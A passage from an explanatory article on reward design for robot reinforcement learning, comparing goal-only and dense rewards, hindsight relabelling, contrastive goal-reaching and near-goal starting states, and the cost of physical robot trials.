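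Wu and colleagues alternated between updating the reward model and the policy on a physical arm for two rounds, each with 50 new attempts. The arm went from taking a carrot off a moving conveyor 32 times out of 50 to 42, and from placing one shuttlecock on another 30 times to 43. When they trained the reward model only once, on all 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 36 times with the carrot and 39 with the shuttlecock. This suggests that updating the reward model more than once helps, but differences that small could be due to chance.

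"Demonstration-free" describes only the reward model, since the starting policies had learned from 20 and 60 demonstrations. The method still needs a correct label for every attempt. If the test counts near misses as successes, the model will learn to predict success whenever the robot is heading for a near miss. Wu and colleagues give partial credit to failed attempts that resemble successes. This may help with attempts that ran out of time, but it could also blur the distinction that RoboReward struggled with.

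### Where the premise holds

Recognising success is usually easier than scoring progress when the finished state is stable, visible and clearly different from common failures, as with an apple on a plate or a closed drawer. In *A Study On Dense And Sparse (visual) Rewards In Robot Policy Learning*, Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayahuitl (2021) found that simulated robots could learn from visual rewards when the target was easy to distinguish, but that performance could drop when the target wasn't clearly visible.

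Success is much harder to recognise when a memory module looks fully inserted but isn't, or when a drawer is surrounded by others just like it. A different sensor can sometimes help. For example, an electrical check could show whether the module is connected when a camera can't. For a folded shirt, it is hard to decide how neat is neat enough, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about what counts as progress.

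The premise fails when success depends on how the robot acted, as with the 3,000-newton scratch, or on what someone wanted. For example, only the patient knows whether the itch has gone, so a robot learning by trial and error would have to ask the patient after every attempt.

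## Goal-only and dense rewards compared by the behaviour they produce

A robot usually learns faster from a dense reward than from a goal-only one, but it doesn't always end up behaving better. Vasan and colleagues tested this on the simulated two-joint arm. They used the same algorithm and settings with three different rewards, and trained 30 policies with each:

| Reward | Rule | Length of an episode |
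|---|---|---|
| Dense | Minus the distance to the target, or 1 inside it | 1,000 steps |
| Every step at the goal | 1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | 1,000 steps |
| Step penalty | −1 at every step | Until the fingertip is in the target and almost at rest |

The arm learned fastest with the dense reward. It learned slowest with the step penalty, and its progress varied most from run to run. But when Vasan and colleagues tested the finished policies in episodes of 5,000 steps, the step-penalty policies did best. These policies reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task with a large target, and about twice as fast on a hard version with a small one. They also spent over 500 more steps of each episode inside the target.

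These averages may differ by a factor of two or three because the step-penalty policies failed less often, rather than because they moved the arm faster. Suppose one policy normally takes 50 steps but fails to reach the target in 2% of episodes. If each failure counts as 5,000 steps, its average is 149 steps, about three times that of a policy that always takes 50.

### How a policy can beat the dense reward on its own measure

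Vasan and colleagues also scored every policy on all three rewards. The step-penalty policies matched the dense-trained ones on the dense reward in the easy version and beat them in the hard one. But policies trained with the other two rewards did badly on the step-penalty task, largely because they struggled to bring the arm almost to rest in the target.

The dense-trained policies could lose on the score they were trained to maximise because a reward only determines which policy is best, and the algorithm still has to find that policy. The best policy under this dense reward also moves quickly to the target and stays there, so a policy that learned to do this from another reward scores well too.

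The step penalty gives the arm no stronger incentive to reach the goal sooner than the reward for every step at the goal does. At the discount factor used in training, arriving at step 20 and staying is worth 27 more than arriving at step 60 under either reward. The difference in behaviour must come from something else in the training.

One possible cause is how the arm spends its practice time. In a fixed episode of 1,000 steps, an arm that arrives after 50 steps spends the other 950 inside the target, so only 5% of its practice goes to reaching it. With the step penalty, a new episode starts on arrival, so the arm spends nearly all of its practice reaching the target.

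Vasan and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their results on two physical arms fit it. The dense-reward episodes lasted only 150 steps, and the step-penalty policies were only slightly faster. But the dense reward was also different, because it depended on how much of the camera image the target filled and how central the target was.

### Counting chance hits

An arm learns nothing useful from the step penalty until it reaches the target by chance. Vasan and colleagues therefore propose measuring the goal-hit rate, which is how often an untrained policy reaches the target in a fixed number of steps. They count hits over 20,000 steps of random actions.

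The number of chance hits depends on the time limit for each attempt. A longer limit gives the arm more time to find the target, but an arm stuck somewhere unhelpful wastes that time. In simulated tests on the two-joint arm and on a task of swinging a ball into a cup, time limits that produced more chance hits also led to better learning.

Vasan and colleagues suggest that about 10 hits in 20,000 steps are enough. Their algorithm stores the latest 100,000 steps and learns from random batches of 256. At 10 hits per 20,000 steps, a full store contains about 50 hits, and about one batch in eight includes a hit. At one hit per 20,000 steps, only one batch in 78 would include one.

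They then used this rule to set up four tasks on physical robots, which learned from camera images with the step penalty:

| Robot | Task | Actions per second | Chance hits in 20,000 steps | Hours of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | Bring the wrist camera close to a bean bag | 25 | 7.8 to 13.0, depending on the time limit | 1.1 |
| UR5 arm | Move to a red target on a screen | 25 | 14.4 | 1.1 |
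| Create, a wheeled robot | Drive to a green sticky note | 22 | 18.8 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a small wheeled robot | Drive to its charger | 10 | 11.0 | 4.4 |

All four robots learned their tasks, with five runs each. The hours leave out resets and battery charging. The Franka's figure may be a mistake, since its 60,000 training steps would take only 40 minutes at 25 steps per second.

Counting the hits took between 13 and 33 minutes per robot, so it is a quick check before hours of training. But a single count is imprecise. If the true average is 10 and the hits are independent, counts of 7 or 13 would be common. The threshold also depends on the sizes of the store and the batches. For the physical experiments, Vasan and colleagues chose tasks and time limits that should work, so the evidence that learning suffers when hits are rare comes from simulation.

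### How far the reaching result extends

In every task where Vasan and colleagues compared the rewards, a robot arm had to reach or approach a target. Random movement has a fair chance of succeeding at this, and the robot doesn't have to complete any earlier stages. They also tried only one dense reward per task. A different balance between distance and the bonus for being inside the target might have produced better policies, so the results don't show that the step penalty beats every dense reward.

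The setups also differed in more than their rewards. The step penalty had a stricter success test, which may account for some of the extra time in the target, because an arm that has learned to stop is more likely to stay there. Vasan and colleagues also treat the time limit as a setting to tune for the step penalty, while the other two rewards had episodes of fixed length.

The mismatch between the undiscounted task and the discounted training matters less here, because moving a two-joint arm to a target in open space involves few risks.

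### When the success signal comes last

Goal-only rewards did much worse on a wider range of tasks in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system, RDA, uses a vision-language model to write dense rewards and revise them based on videos of the trained robots. The paper compares RDA with three alternatives on 12 simulated tabletop tasks, including pick-and-place and inserting a peg. GPT-4.1 also rated from videos how closely each robot followed its instructions, with a maximum score of 1.

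| Reward | Success rate | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-only | 17% | 0.28 |
| Dense, written by people | 74% | 0.68 |
| Dense, written by Eureka | 87% | 0.87 |
| Dense, written by RDA | 90% | 0.95 |

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues describe the goal-only reward as a lower bound on performance. Neither the algorithm nor the amount of practice explains the contrast with the reaching study. Both studies used Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning method, and each tabletop policy trained for 50 million steps, hundreds of times more than Vasan and colleagues' physical robots.

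The training settings may have put the goal-only reward at a disadvantage, though. The discount factor was 0.95, so a success 100 steps away counted for only 0.6% of its value, compared with 37% at a factor of 0.99. The reward was also 1 for success and 0 otherwise, without the step penalty that can speed up exploration. Training tuned for a goal-only reward might have achieved more than 17%.

Tuning probably wouldn't have been enough for the hardest task, plugging in a charger. The arm has to pick up the charger and bring it to within 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees of its final position in the socket. An untrained policy will almost never do all of this by chance. The dense rewards written by people and by Eureka failed too, and only RDA's rewards solved the task.

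Dense rewards also did poorly on four tasks for a simulated humanoid. The success rate with human-written rewards was only 8%. RDA succeeded 42% of the time and Eureka slightly more often, but Eureka's robots often didn't follow their instructions. One was supposed to walk up to a package and push it gently to its destination, but threw it there instead. An early RDA policy delivered the package every time by leaning on it with its torso, and RDA then changed the reward to require contact with both hands.

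A goal-only reward for the package's final position would also have rewarded the throw. The dense reward has an advantage only if a person or model detects the throw and adds a term for the missing requirement. Each added term can also cause new problems. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it at the basket.

### Why walking rewards have so many terms

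Designers of walking robots almost always use dense rewards. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 16 reward terms. Four of them reward the robot for matching the requested speed and turning rate, keeping a regular gait and lifting its feet. The other 12 penalise behaviour such as slipping, tilting and jerky commands. The weights range from 0.000025 for joint acceleration to 10 for exceeding a joint's limits, partly because the terms measure quantities in very different units.

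Dense rewards may not need many terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* that walking rewards often have more than 20 terms. Theirs has fewer than 10, and they added a term only when they needed it. With thousands of simulated robots practising in parallel, training took 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the policies also worked on two models of physical humanoid robot.

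One reward design includes a bonus for every step on which the robot hasn't fallen, which reduces the incentive to fall early. Its penalties start small and increase as the robot stays up for longer, which makes early exploration easier.

Neither paper compares its reward with a goal-only one, so they don't show that a goal-only reward would fail. But a goal-only rule that rewards every step spent upright at the requested speed would not penalize slipping feet or strained joints, and an engineer running the policy on an expensive machine has good reason to care about both.

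Penalties alone may not produce a natural gait. Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the company's account of training its own humanoid, says that reinforcement learning might produce a gait without human features such as heel strikes and swinging arms. The company therefore rewards the robot for imitating recorded human walking, and adds terms for speed, power use and robustness. This method requires recordings but avoids having to define a natural gait in a formula.

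### Faster learning and longer routes

Rewards along the way can reduce the computation needed for learning but lead to a longer route. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* for a simple class of tasks. They analyse value iteration, which repeatedly updates the predicted return of every situation using the predictions for neighbouring situations. When only the goal is rewarded, each round extends the useful predictions one step further back from the goal. In one of their grids, the start is eight steps from the goal, so the calculation needs eight rounds before the agent can find its way.

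Adding rewards at two checkpoints cuts this to three rounds, the length of the longest gap between rewards. The agent still takes the shortest path, because every route passes through the same checkpoints in the same order. But when routes have different checkpoints, the agent may choose a longer route to collect more rewards.

Zhai and colleagues trained an agent in a maze with three routes through locked doors, where picking up a key or opening a door earned 2 points. With 10 points for reaching the goal, the agent learned a 24-step route that collected 12 points on the way. With 1,000 points for the goal, it eventually learned the shortest route, which took 12 steps and collected only 4 points on the way.

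With a discount factor of 0.9, arriving 12 steps sooner adds only about 2 points when the goal reward is 10, and the points for extra keys and doors can outweigh that. When the goal reward is 1,000, arriving 12 steps sooner adds about 203 points, far more than all the keys and doors together. The larger reward didn't delay the first successes much. After 150 practice episodes, the agent reached the goal in every test with the 1,000-point reward and in 99% of tests with the 10-point one, but it took about 3,000 episodes to settle on the shortest route.

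Checkpoint rewards are safest when the agent can collect each of them only once per episode. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with a small version of Pac-Man, in which the agent has to eat every pellet without being caught by a ghost. These are the win rates with 10 points for winning, −10 for losing and various extra rewards:

| Extra reward | After 1,000 episodes | After 1,500 | After 2,500 |
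|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 89.5% | 96.0% |
| 1 per pellet | 78.0% | 92.6% | 98.4% |
| 1 per pellet and 1 per step survived | 2.5% | 2.2% | 12.9% |

The pellet reward mainly saved time, since the agent without it had almost caught up by the end. The survival reward did lasting harm because the agent concentrated on dodging the ghost. A similar bonus helps a walking robot because staying upright is part of its task, but in Pac-Man it draws the agent away from finishing the game.

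The proof assumes that every action has a fixed result and that all checkpoints give the same reward. It also counts rounds of calculation, not attempts by a robot. Value iteration updates every situation in each round, so unlike a robot, it never has to find the goal by luck. A robot may therefore gain more from checkpoints than the proof suggests. In a similar maze with three routes, an agent that learned by trial and error for 80 episodes succeeded in all 100 tests with checkpoint rewards, but in only 10 of 100 without them.

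### Starting with the goal and adding distance later

A designer can also use both kinds of reward in turn. In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) started training with a goal-only reward and later added a reward for getting closer to the goal. This added reward was potential-based, so it didn't change which policy was best. They compared this order with the reverse order and with using either reward throughout. They were inspired by toddlers, who explore freely before they pursue particular goals.

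The largest gain was on a simulated UR5 arm that had to reach targets in random places. These are its average scores:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Goal-only throughout | 0 |
| Dense throughout | 64.2 |
| Goal-only, then dense after 1/12 of training | 65.5 |
| Goal-only, then dense after 2/12 | 65.7 |
| Goal-only, then dense after 3/12 | 94.2 |
| Dense, then goal-only, at any of these times | 0 |

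Only the latest switch clearly beat the dense reward. Park and colleagues chose the three switching times by hand, and the best one differed between tasks. In a simulated spacecraft landing, switching after 3/12 of training gave the best score, 168.9, but switching after 2/12 gave 63.4, below the roughly 140 from either reward alone. In a simulated playroom, however, all three switching times beat both unchanging rewards.

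Park and colleagues argue that the early goal-only phase gives the network a wider range of experience and a better starting point for later learning. This is plausible, because without a reward for closeness, nothing trains the arm to keep repeating the same direct movements. But on the UR5 task, this phase probably produced hardly any successes, since an arm trained with the goal-only reward throughout still scored 0. So the benefit seems to come from varied movement before the dense reward begins, and a designer might get it by adding random exploration instead.

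### Which features of a task decide

Park and colleagues' simulated UR5 arm learned nothing from a goal-only reward, while Vasan and colleagues' physical UR5 learned a reaching task from one in about an hour. The simulated arm had to get very close to its target among randomly placed obstacles. The physical arm succeeded once the target filled 1.5% of its camera image, and its time limit allowed it to reach the target by chance many times. The rewards also differed in form, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that how easily a robot can reach the goal by chance matters more than the type of robot.

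*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses a series of velocities and earns most of its reward for ending close to a target. Its learning speed depends on its chance of hitting the target. Let d be the initial distance between the target and the agent's average end point, measured in units that grow with the size of the target and the amount of random exploration. When d is large, the learning time is roughly proportional to e^(d²/2)/d². Starting 5 units away instead of 3 makes learning take several hundred times longer.

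The learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the agent has to get right, but not with the number of time steps. Plugging in a charger is therefore hard to learn from a goal-only reward mainly because position, angle and grip all have to be right at the same time. However, the agent in this model can't react during an attempt, and longer tasks often give a real robot more things to get right.

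If the robot often reaches the goal by chance, a goal-only reward is a good choice when the final policy matters more than the speed of training. It is especially useful when the obvious measure of progress is misleading, as it was for the arm behind the board. If the robot rarely reaches the goal by chance, the designer needs dense rewards or some other help. Checkpoint rewards are the safest option when the robot has to pass the checkpoints anyway and can't collect the same reward twice. When it matters how the robot moves, as in walking, the designer has to specify that somehow, even if the goal is easy to reach.

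Goal-only and dense rewards sometimes lead to equally good policies. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation, with five runs for each reward. With a goal-only reward, a penalty of 1 per step plus 100 points for success, the agent learned more slowly than with a dense reward but performed equally well by the end. For a task like this, a designer can choose by weighing the extra training against the work of writing the dense reward.

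## Learning when the goal is almost never reached by chance

When a robot almost never reaches the goal by chance, as in plugging in a charger, it learns almost nothing from a goal-only reward. Researchers have found ways to keep the simple reward anyway. The algorithm can treat a failed attempt as a success at reaching a different goal, it can learn which situations tend to follow which actions, or it can have the robot practise from starting points close to the goal. None of these methods requires anyone to score progress, but each requires some other knowledge about the task.

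### Treating a miss as a hit on another target

A hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right has learned how to score in a net placed further to the right. Andrychowicz and colleagues based hindsight relabelling on this idea and illustrated it with a switch puzzle. Suppose three switches are all off (000), the target is all on (111), and an episode allows three flips. A flip earns 0 if it produces the target pattern and −1 otherwise.

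| Flip | Before | After | Reward if the target is 111 | Reward if the target is 001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First switch | 000 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Third switch | 100 | 101 | −1 | −1 |
| First switch | 101 | 001 | −1 | 0 |

With the real target, every reward is −1, so the algorithm learns nothing useful. It keeps this record of the attempt, but it also stores a copy in which the final pattern, 001, replaces the target. In that copy, the last flip earns 0. The copy is accurate because flipping the first switch turns 101 into 001 whatever the target is.

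Using three flips to get from 000 to 001 is inefficient, since one is enough. This does little harm because the algorithm learns from single steps instead of copying whole episodes. However, the algorithm must be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions it chose for another purpose.

The lesson about 001 helps with 111 because the policy is goal-conditioned, meaning it takes both the current pattern and the target as inputs. After enough relabelled episodes with different endings, the network can learn the general rule of flipping a switch that differs from the target. It can then reach targets it has never reached before. With relabelling, the algorithm that had failed beyond 13 switches easily solved the puzzle with 50. Fifty switches have about 1.1 quadrillion patterns, so the algorithm can have tried only a minute fraction of them.

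Relabelling can mislead when luck decides the outcome. Suppose a thrown ball lands in one of ten places at random. If the algorithm stores each throw once with its real target and once with the place where the ball landed as the target, 55% of the stored throws hit their target, although the true rate is 10%.

### Pushing, sliding and lifting

Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated Fetch arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a point on a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. An attempt succeeded if the object ended within 7 centimetres of the target, or 20 for the puck.

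Without relabelling, the arm learned none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions led to some progress with the puck but none with the box. With relabelling, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly.

The choice of substitute goals mattered most for the puck. Using the object's final position as the goal was good enough for the two box tasks, but only relabelling each step with positions that the object reached later in the same episode came close to solving the sliding task. Four or eight relabelled copies of each step worked best. More than eight worked less well because too few records still had the real target.

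Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode, though the arm learned faster when the targets varied. So a designer who cares about only one target may do better by training with many.

Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't train any policy for the lifting task until they started half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. The lifting policy they tried on the physical robot had trained with four copies of each step, relabelled with positions from later in the episode.

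### Why the simple distance rewards failed

The same study replaced the goal-only reward with dense rewards based on the distance between object and target. Agents trained with these rewards solved none of the three tasks, with or without relabelling. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object didn't help.

One of the two reasons Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest is that the reward and the success test measure different things. Their best dense reward was minus the squared distance to the goal, with distance in metres. Moving a box from 20 centimetres away to 8 centimetres away raises this reward from −0.04 to −0.0064, 84% of the possible improvement, but the attempt still fails.

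The other is that a distance reward penalises clumsy pushes, which are all the arm can make early in training. Suppose a push is equally likely to move the box 10 centimetres closer or 10 centimetres further away. From 20 centimetres, the reward becomes −0.01 or −0.09, which averages −0.05. Leaving the box alone gives −0.04. The arm therefore does better on average by never touching the box, and Andrychowicz and colleagues saw this behaviour in some of their experiments.

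These results show that the obvious formula for a dense reward may not be enough, even for pushing a box across a table. Dense rewards may still be able to teach such tasks, since Popov and colleagues' five-term reward taught a harder one.

### What relabelling needs to know

Relabelling works only if the designer can find, for any situation, a goal that the situation satisfies. This is easy for the box, because the goal is a position and the box always has one. The success test also has to work for every substitute goal. A classifier that recognises only a fully inserted memory module can't detect whether an attempt reached some other position, so it can't supply the new rewards.

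Some tasks have no natural set of alternative goals. When a robot fails to fold a shirt, the designer could treat the exact heap of cloth it produced as a goal, but learning to make particular heaps may not teach the robot much about folding.

The failed attempts also have to leave the box in different places. If the arm never touches the box, the only substitute goal is the box's starting position, and every action achieves that equally well. This is probably why starting with the box in the gripper helped so much with lifting.

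### Learning what tends to follow what

*A Single Goal is All You Need* addresses tasks on which relabelling isn't enough. The designer supplies one example of the finished state, such as a block in the correct bin, and the robot aims for that state in every attempt. The robot receives no reward, even when it succeeds.

The method trains two networks. One turns a situation s and an action a into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a). The other turns a later situation into a list of the same length, ψ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score, written φ(s, a)·ψ. Training repeats these steps:

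1. Pick a moment from a past attempt, with its situation s and action a.
2. Pick a situation s₁ that followed it in the same attempt, after a random delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay averages about 100 steps.
3. Mix in other situations, s₂ to s_N, that followed different moments.
4. Adjust both networks so that s₁ gets a higher similarity score than the rest.

The fourth step uses a loss, a number that training makes as small as possible:

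−log [ e^(φ(s, a)·ψ(s₁)) / (e^(φ(s, a)·ψ(s₁)) + … + e^(φ(s, a)·ψ(s_N))) ]

The fraction is the probability that the networks assign to the correct candidate. If all four candidates have equal scores, this probability is 25% and the loss is 1.39. If the correct candidate scores 2 and the others score 0, the probability rises to 71% and the loss falls to 0.34. The full method adds a small penalty to keep the scores under control.

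This guessing game produces a value function. When the loss is as low as possible, the similarity score for a goal g is

φ(s, a)·ψ(g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g)

Here p(g | s, a) is the discounted probability of being at the goal after taking action a in situation s, and p(g) is how common the goal is in the records overall. Suppose p(g) is 2%, and p(g | s, a) is 4% for one action and 1% for another. Their scores are log 2 and log ½, or about 0.69 and −0.69. Because p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal. The policy learns to choose high-scoring actions, with some randomness to keep its behaviour varied.

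### Success without lucky hits

The researchers tested the method on three tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm and on a spiral maze. They first let a policy act at random to check how hard the tasks and the maze were.

| Task | Random attempts, none successful | Average number of attempts before the method's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Moving a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
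| Inserting a peg | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

The 600,000 attempts at each arm task took 75 million steps, and none succeeded. The chance of success per attempt is therefore very probably below 1 in 200,000. A random policy would then have less than an 8% chance of succeeding even once in 15,895 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for these results.

Long before its first success, the arm learned to move its hand around, then nudge the object, and then pick it up. It also did things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Separate training runs arrived at different solutions. In one, the arm pushed the block against a wall and flicked it into the other bin, while in another it picked the block up and dropped it in gently.

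Other algorithms that aimed for the same single goal rarely reached it. They included Soft Actor-Critic with a unit reward, with a unit reward plus relabelling, and with a dense reward. A method that proposes its own intermediate goals solved only the maze task. The dense reward's failure is odd because earlier work had solved the arm tasks with dense rewards, so it may be due more to the training settings than to the reward. The researchers did check that the algorithm was increasing its dense reward during training.

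More surprisingly, the same contrastive method worked considerably better when the robot always aimed for the hard goal than when it practised on goals that people had chosen to range from easy to hard. The policy's updates still used many goals, drawn from situations the robot had reached, and performance dropped when they used only the hard one. The method therefore keeps the central idea of relabelling, that a robot can learn from wherever it ends up.

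### Why the robot explores

Until the robot reaches the goal, its records contain no example of it, so the value function's similarity score for the goal should be meaningless. The researchers expected the method to fail for this reason and couldn't explain why it didn't.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. They assume that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the situations that follow. The policy is then maximising the expected value of

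ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …

This is a return in which the reward at each step is the current situation's similarity to the goal. So the method does have a dense reward, but the networks produce it, and it changes as they learn.

Before training, ψ gives nearly the same list for every situation, so every situation looks similar to the goal. Suppose the goal's list is (1, 0, 0) and two other places have the lists (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44). Each has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal. Once the robot has visited both places, training makes their lists more different from each other. The 0.9 they share doesn't help distinguish them, so their lists move towards (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and their similarity to the goal falls towards 0. Places the robot hasn't visited still look similar to the goal, so it goes there next. Once it reaches the goal, the situations along the successful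 route become more similar to the goal, and the robot starts to repeat that route.

The step penalty speeds up exploration in much the same way, by lowering the predictions for places the robot has already tried. Bastankhah and colleagues make a similar comparison with R-MAX, a classic algorithm that assumes every unexplored situation is as good as possible.

They tested the explanation by altering the similarities in a simulated maze of four rooms. When they gave one patch of floor the goal's own list, the agent was strongly drawn to it, often making a detour there even on attempts that later reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's list, the agent avoided the room and found another route. In a separate test, they moved a partly trained agent close to the goal, and it went to the nearest region that resembled the goal even when a shorter path led straight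 to the goal.

The lists matter more than the neural networks. A simplified version that stored a list for each situation in a table, with no network, still explored well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A version that stored only one similarity number for each pair of situations needed about 100 times as much experience.

This explanation seems convincing for mazes and puzzles, where most of the evidence comes from. For the Sawyer arm, Bastankhah and colleagues report only that the similarities rise and fall as expected when it moves a block between bins. Their proof also assumes that the goal's list stays fixed and that all situations start out equally similar to it, which isn't quite true in practice.

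The method replaces the reward with a representation, lists of numbers that determine which situations count as similar. The networks learn this representation, but the designer chooses what they observe. The designer has little control over the robot's detours, such as punching lids, which may be harmless in a simulator but less so with a real arm.

An impossible goal is another risk. In one maze experiment from *A Single Goal is All You Need*, the agent headed for an unreachable goal and got stuck. In Bastankhah and colleagues' simplified version, the agent explored the whole maze and then wandered at random forever. A designer would not be able to tell from either behavior whether the goal was impossible or only hard.

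### Starting some attempts close to the goal

Suppose a task has four stages, and an untrained robot has a 1% chance of getting through each. If it starts from the beginning, it succeeds about once in 100 million attempts. If it starts with only the last stage left, it succeeds about once in 100. Once it has mastered that stage, an attempt that starts one stage earlier also succeeds about once in 100, and so on back to the beginning, so the robot never has to get through all four stages by chance.

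*AlphaNIST* (Zhang, Akinola and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a standard test of robotic assembly, a board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The board has 20 parts to fit, including pegs, gears, electrical connectors and nuts, some as small as 4 millimetres. A simulated Franka arm receives a reward of 1 when the part is within a millimetre of its final position, and the episode then ends. The arm also receives a small penalty for large commands, fast joints and high torques, but this penalty does not measure progress.

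The starting states come from a method called OmniReset, which Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, developed for simulated objects. The user names the object, its finished position and the robot's workspace. The software then builds the starting states:

1. It puts the object in its finished position and applies small random forces to knock it loose, which gives a range of partly assembled positions.
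2. It calculates 1,000 ways for the gripper to hold the object.
3. It combines these into scenes with the object lying on the table, held in the air or almost in place.
4. It runs the simulator briefly on each scene and discards any that are physically impossible.

Nobody demonstrates the task, and the states have no set order. Yin and colleagues found that the robot still learned backwards, first from the nearly finished states and later from those where the object was loose. Their reward also included distance terms, which Zhang and colleagues left out.

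In a large collection of starting states, many are too easy or too hard for the robot to learn from at a given time. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose each state with a probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) plus a small constant, where p is the robot's recent success rate from that state. The square root is 0.5 when the robot succeeds half the time, about 0.1 when it succeeds 1% of the time, and 0 when it always or never succeeds, which leaves only the constant.

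The rule comes from *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), which tested a version of it on threading a nut onto a bolt. With about a million simulated robots practising in parallel, the success rate reached 70%, compared with 6% when all starting states were equally likely. On an easier task, inserting a rod, both approaches reached about 98% with enough simulated robots.

### One policy for twenty parts

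Zhang and colleagues compared one policy trained on all 20 parts with 20 policies trained on one part each. They also tried adding two dense reward terms, one for bringing the gripper near the part and one for aligning the part with its final orientation.

| Training | Goal-only reward | With dense terms |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all 20 parts | 98.2% | 17.8% |
| 20 separate policies, on average | 81.4% | 78.3% |

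These success rates cover every kind of starting state, including partly assembled ones, so they don't measure how often the robot succeeds when a part is lying loose on the table. For three small parts (a nut, a peg and a rod), the separate policies succeeded at most 0.3% of the time from random starting positions, mainly because they couldn't pick the parts up reliably. Starting near the goal evidently wasn't enough for them to learn these parts. The shared policy learned all three, perhaps because it could practise grasping on larger parts.

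The collapse of the shared policy with dense terms is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the terms favour different partial solutions for differently shaped parts. The weights may also be a problem, because each term has a weight of 0.01 per step and an episode can last 375 steps. If both terms can reach 1, an arm that holds a part near its slot without inserting it could collect up to 7.5, while finishing earns 1 and ends the episode. The same incentive kept Popov and colleagues' arm holding its brick. A better-balanced dense reward might have done much better, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of reward is best for assembly.

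The goal-only policy found solutions that nobody had specified. It dropped a peg it was holding by the middle and picked it up again near one end, which left enough of the peg free to insert. It also turned a small nut along its thread by tapping one side repeatedly.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies to fit several parts in one episode, in any order, and rewarded them only when every part was in place. The success rate fell from 99% with one part to 92% with five and 84% with ten. In one episode, the robot fetched a distant connector and left it nearby, fitted a rod, and then inserted the connector.

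### The price in computing and knowledge

The 98.2% policy trained with about 64,000 simulated robots for a total of roughly 52 billion steps. A single robot acting 25 times a second would need 66 years to take that many steps. In simulation, the training took 410 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while the 20 separate policies took 16,100 GPU-hours.

In a separate evaluation, success rose from 39% when training used about 1,000 simulated robots to 87% with 8,000 and 97% with 256,000. With 256,000 robots, success was 84% when all starting states were equally likely.

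*AlphaNIST* has been tested only in simulation, and Zhang and colleagues haven't yet trained a policy to fit all 20 parts in one episode. Related work suggests that moving to a physical robot will be difficult. *A Balanced Data Diet* trained policies for three of the board's tasks, converted them to work from camera images and ran them on a real arm without further training. The policies meshed a gear in 47 of 50 attempts and inserted a rod in 30 of 49, but threaded a nut in only 18 of 48. In simulation, the same camera-based policies succeeded at least about 90% of the time on all three tasks.

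Starting near the goal requires a simulator that the designer can set to any state, along with accurate models of the parts and their finished positions. Yin and colleagues' generator also assumes a single rigid object and does not always find good grasps on complicated shapes. These requirements are easy to meet for a nut, whose manufacturer has its exact dimensions, but not for a shirt. Without a simulator, someone would have to thread the nut partway onto the bolt by hand before each attempt.

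## What trial and error costs on a physical robot

A physical robot makes one attempt at a time, while a simulator can run thousands of copies of a robot at once and restart them instantly. Someone usually has to put the objects back before the physical robot can try again. Its joints and gripper wear out, and a bad movement can break the robot or something near it. With a goal-only reward, a person often has to judge each attempt too, and take over when the robot gets stuck.

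### From simulated attempts to robot hours

*A Single Goal is All You Need* reports how many attempts, each 125 steps long, a simulated arm made before its first success. Suppose a physical arm needed the same number, acted 10 times a second and took 10 seconds to reset.

| Task | Attempts before the first success | Hours of practice | Hours of resets | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a lid on a box | 3,197 | 11 | 9 | 20 |
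| Moving a block to another bin | 9,329 | 32 | 26 | 58 |
| Inserting a peg | 15,895 | 55 | 44 | 99 |

At eight hours a day, the arm would need more than seven days to succeed at the block task once. Comparing two rewards, with five runs of each, would take ten times as long.

Putting a block back may take only ten seconds, but cleaning an espresso machine takes longer. Resets can also be slow when there is nothing to put back. When Mahmood and colleagues trained a UR5 arm to reach for targets, resets and other pauses took up almost half of the three-hour session.

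Repeated trials also wear robots down. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), an essay by a robotics researcher at Google, argues for working in simulation partly because thousands of robots that wear down at different rates are hard to maintain. Uneven wear could also affect learning, because a movement that works on a new gripper may fail on a worn one.

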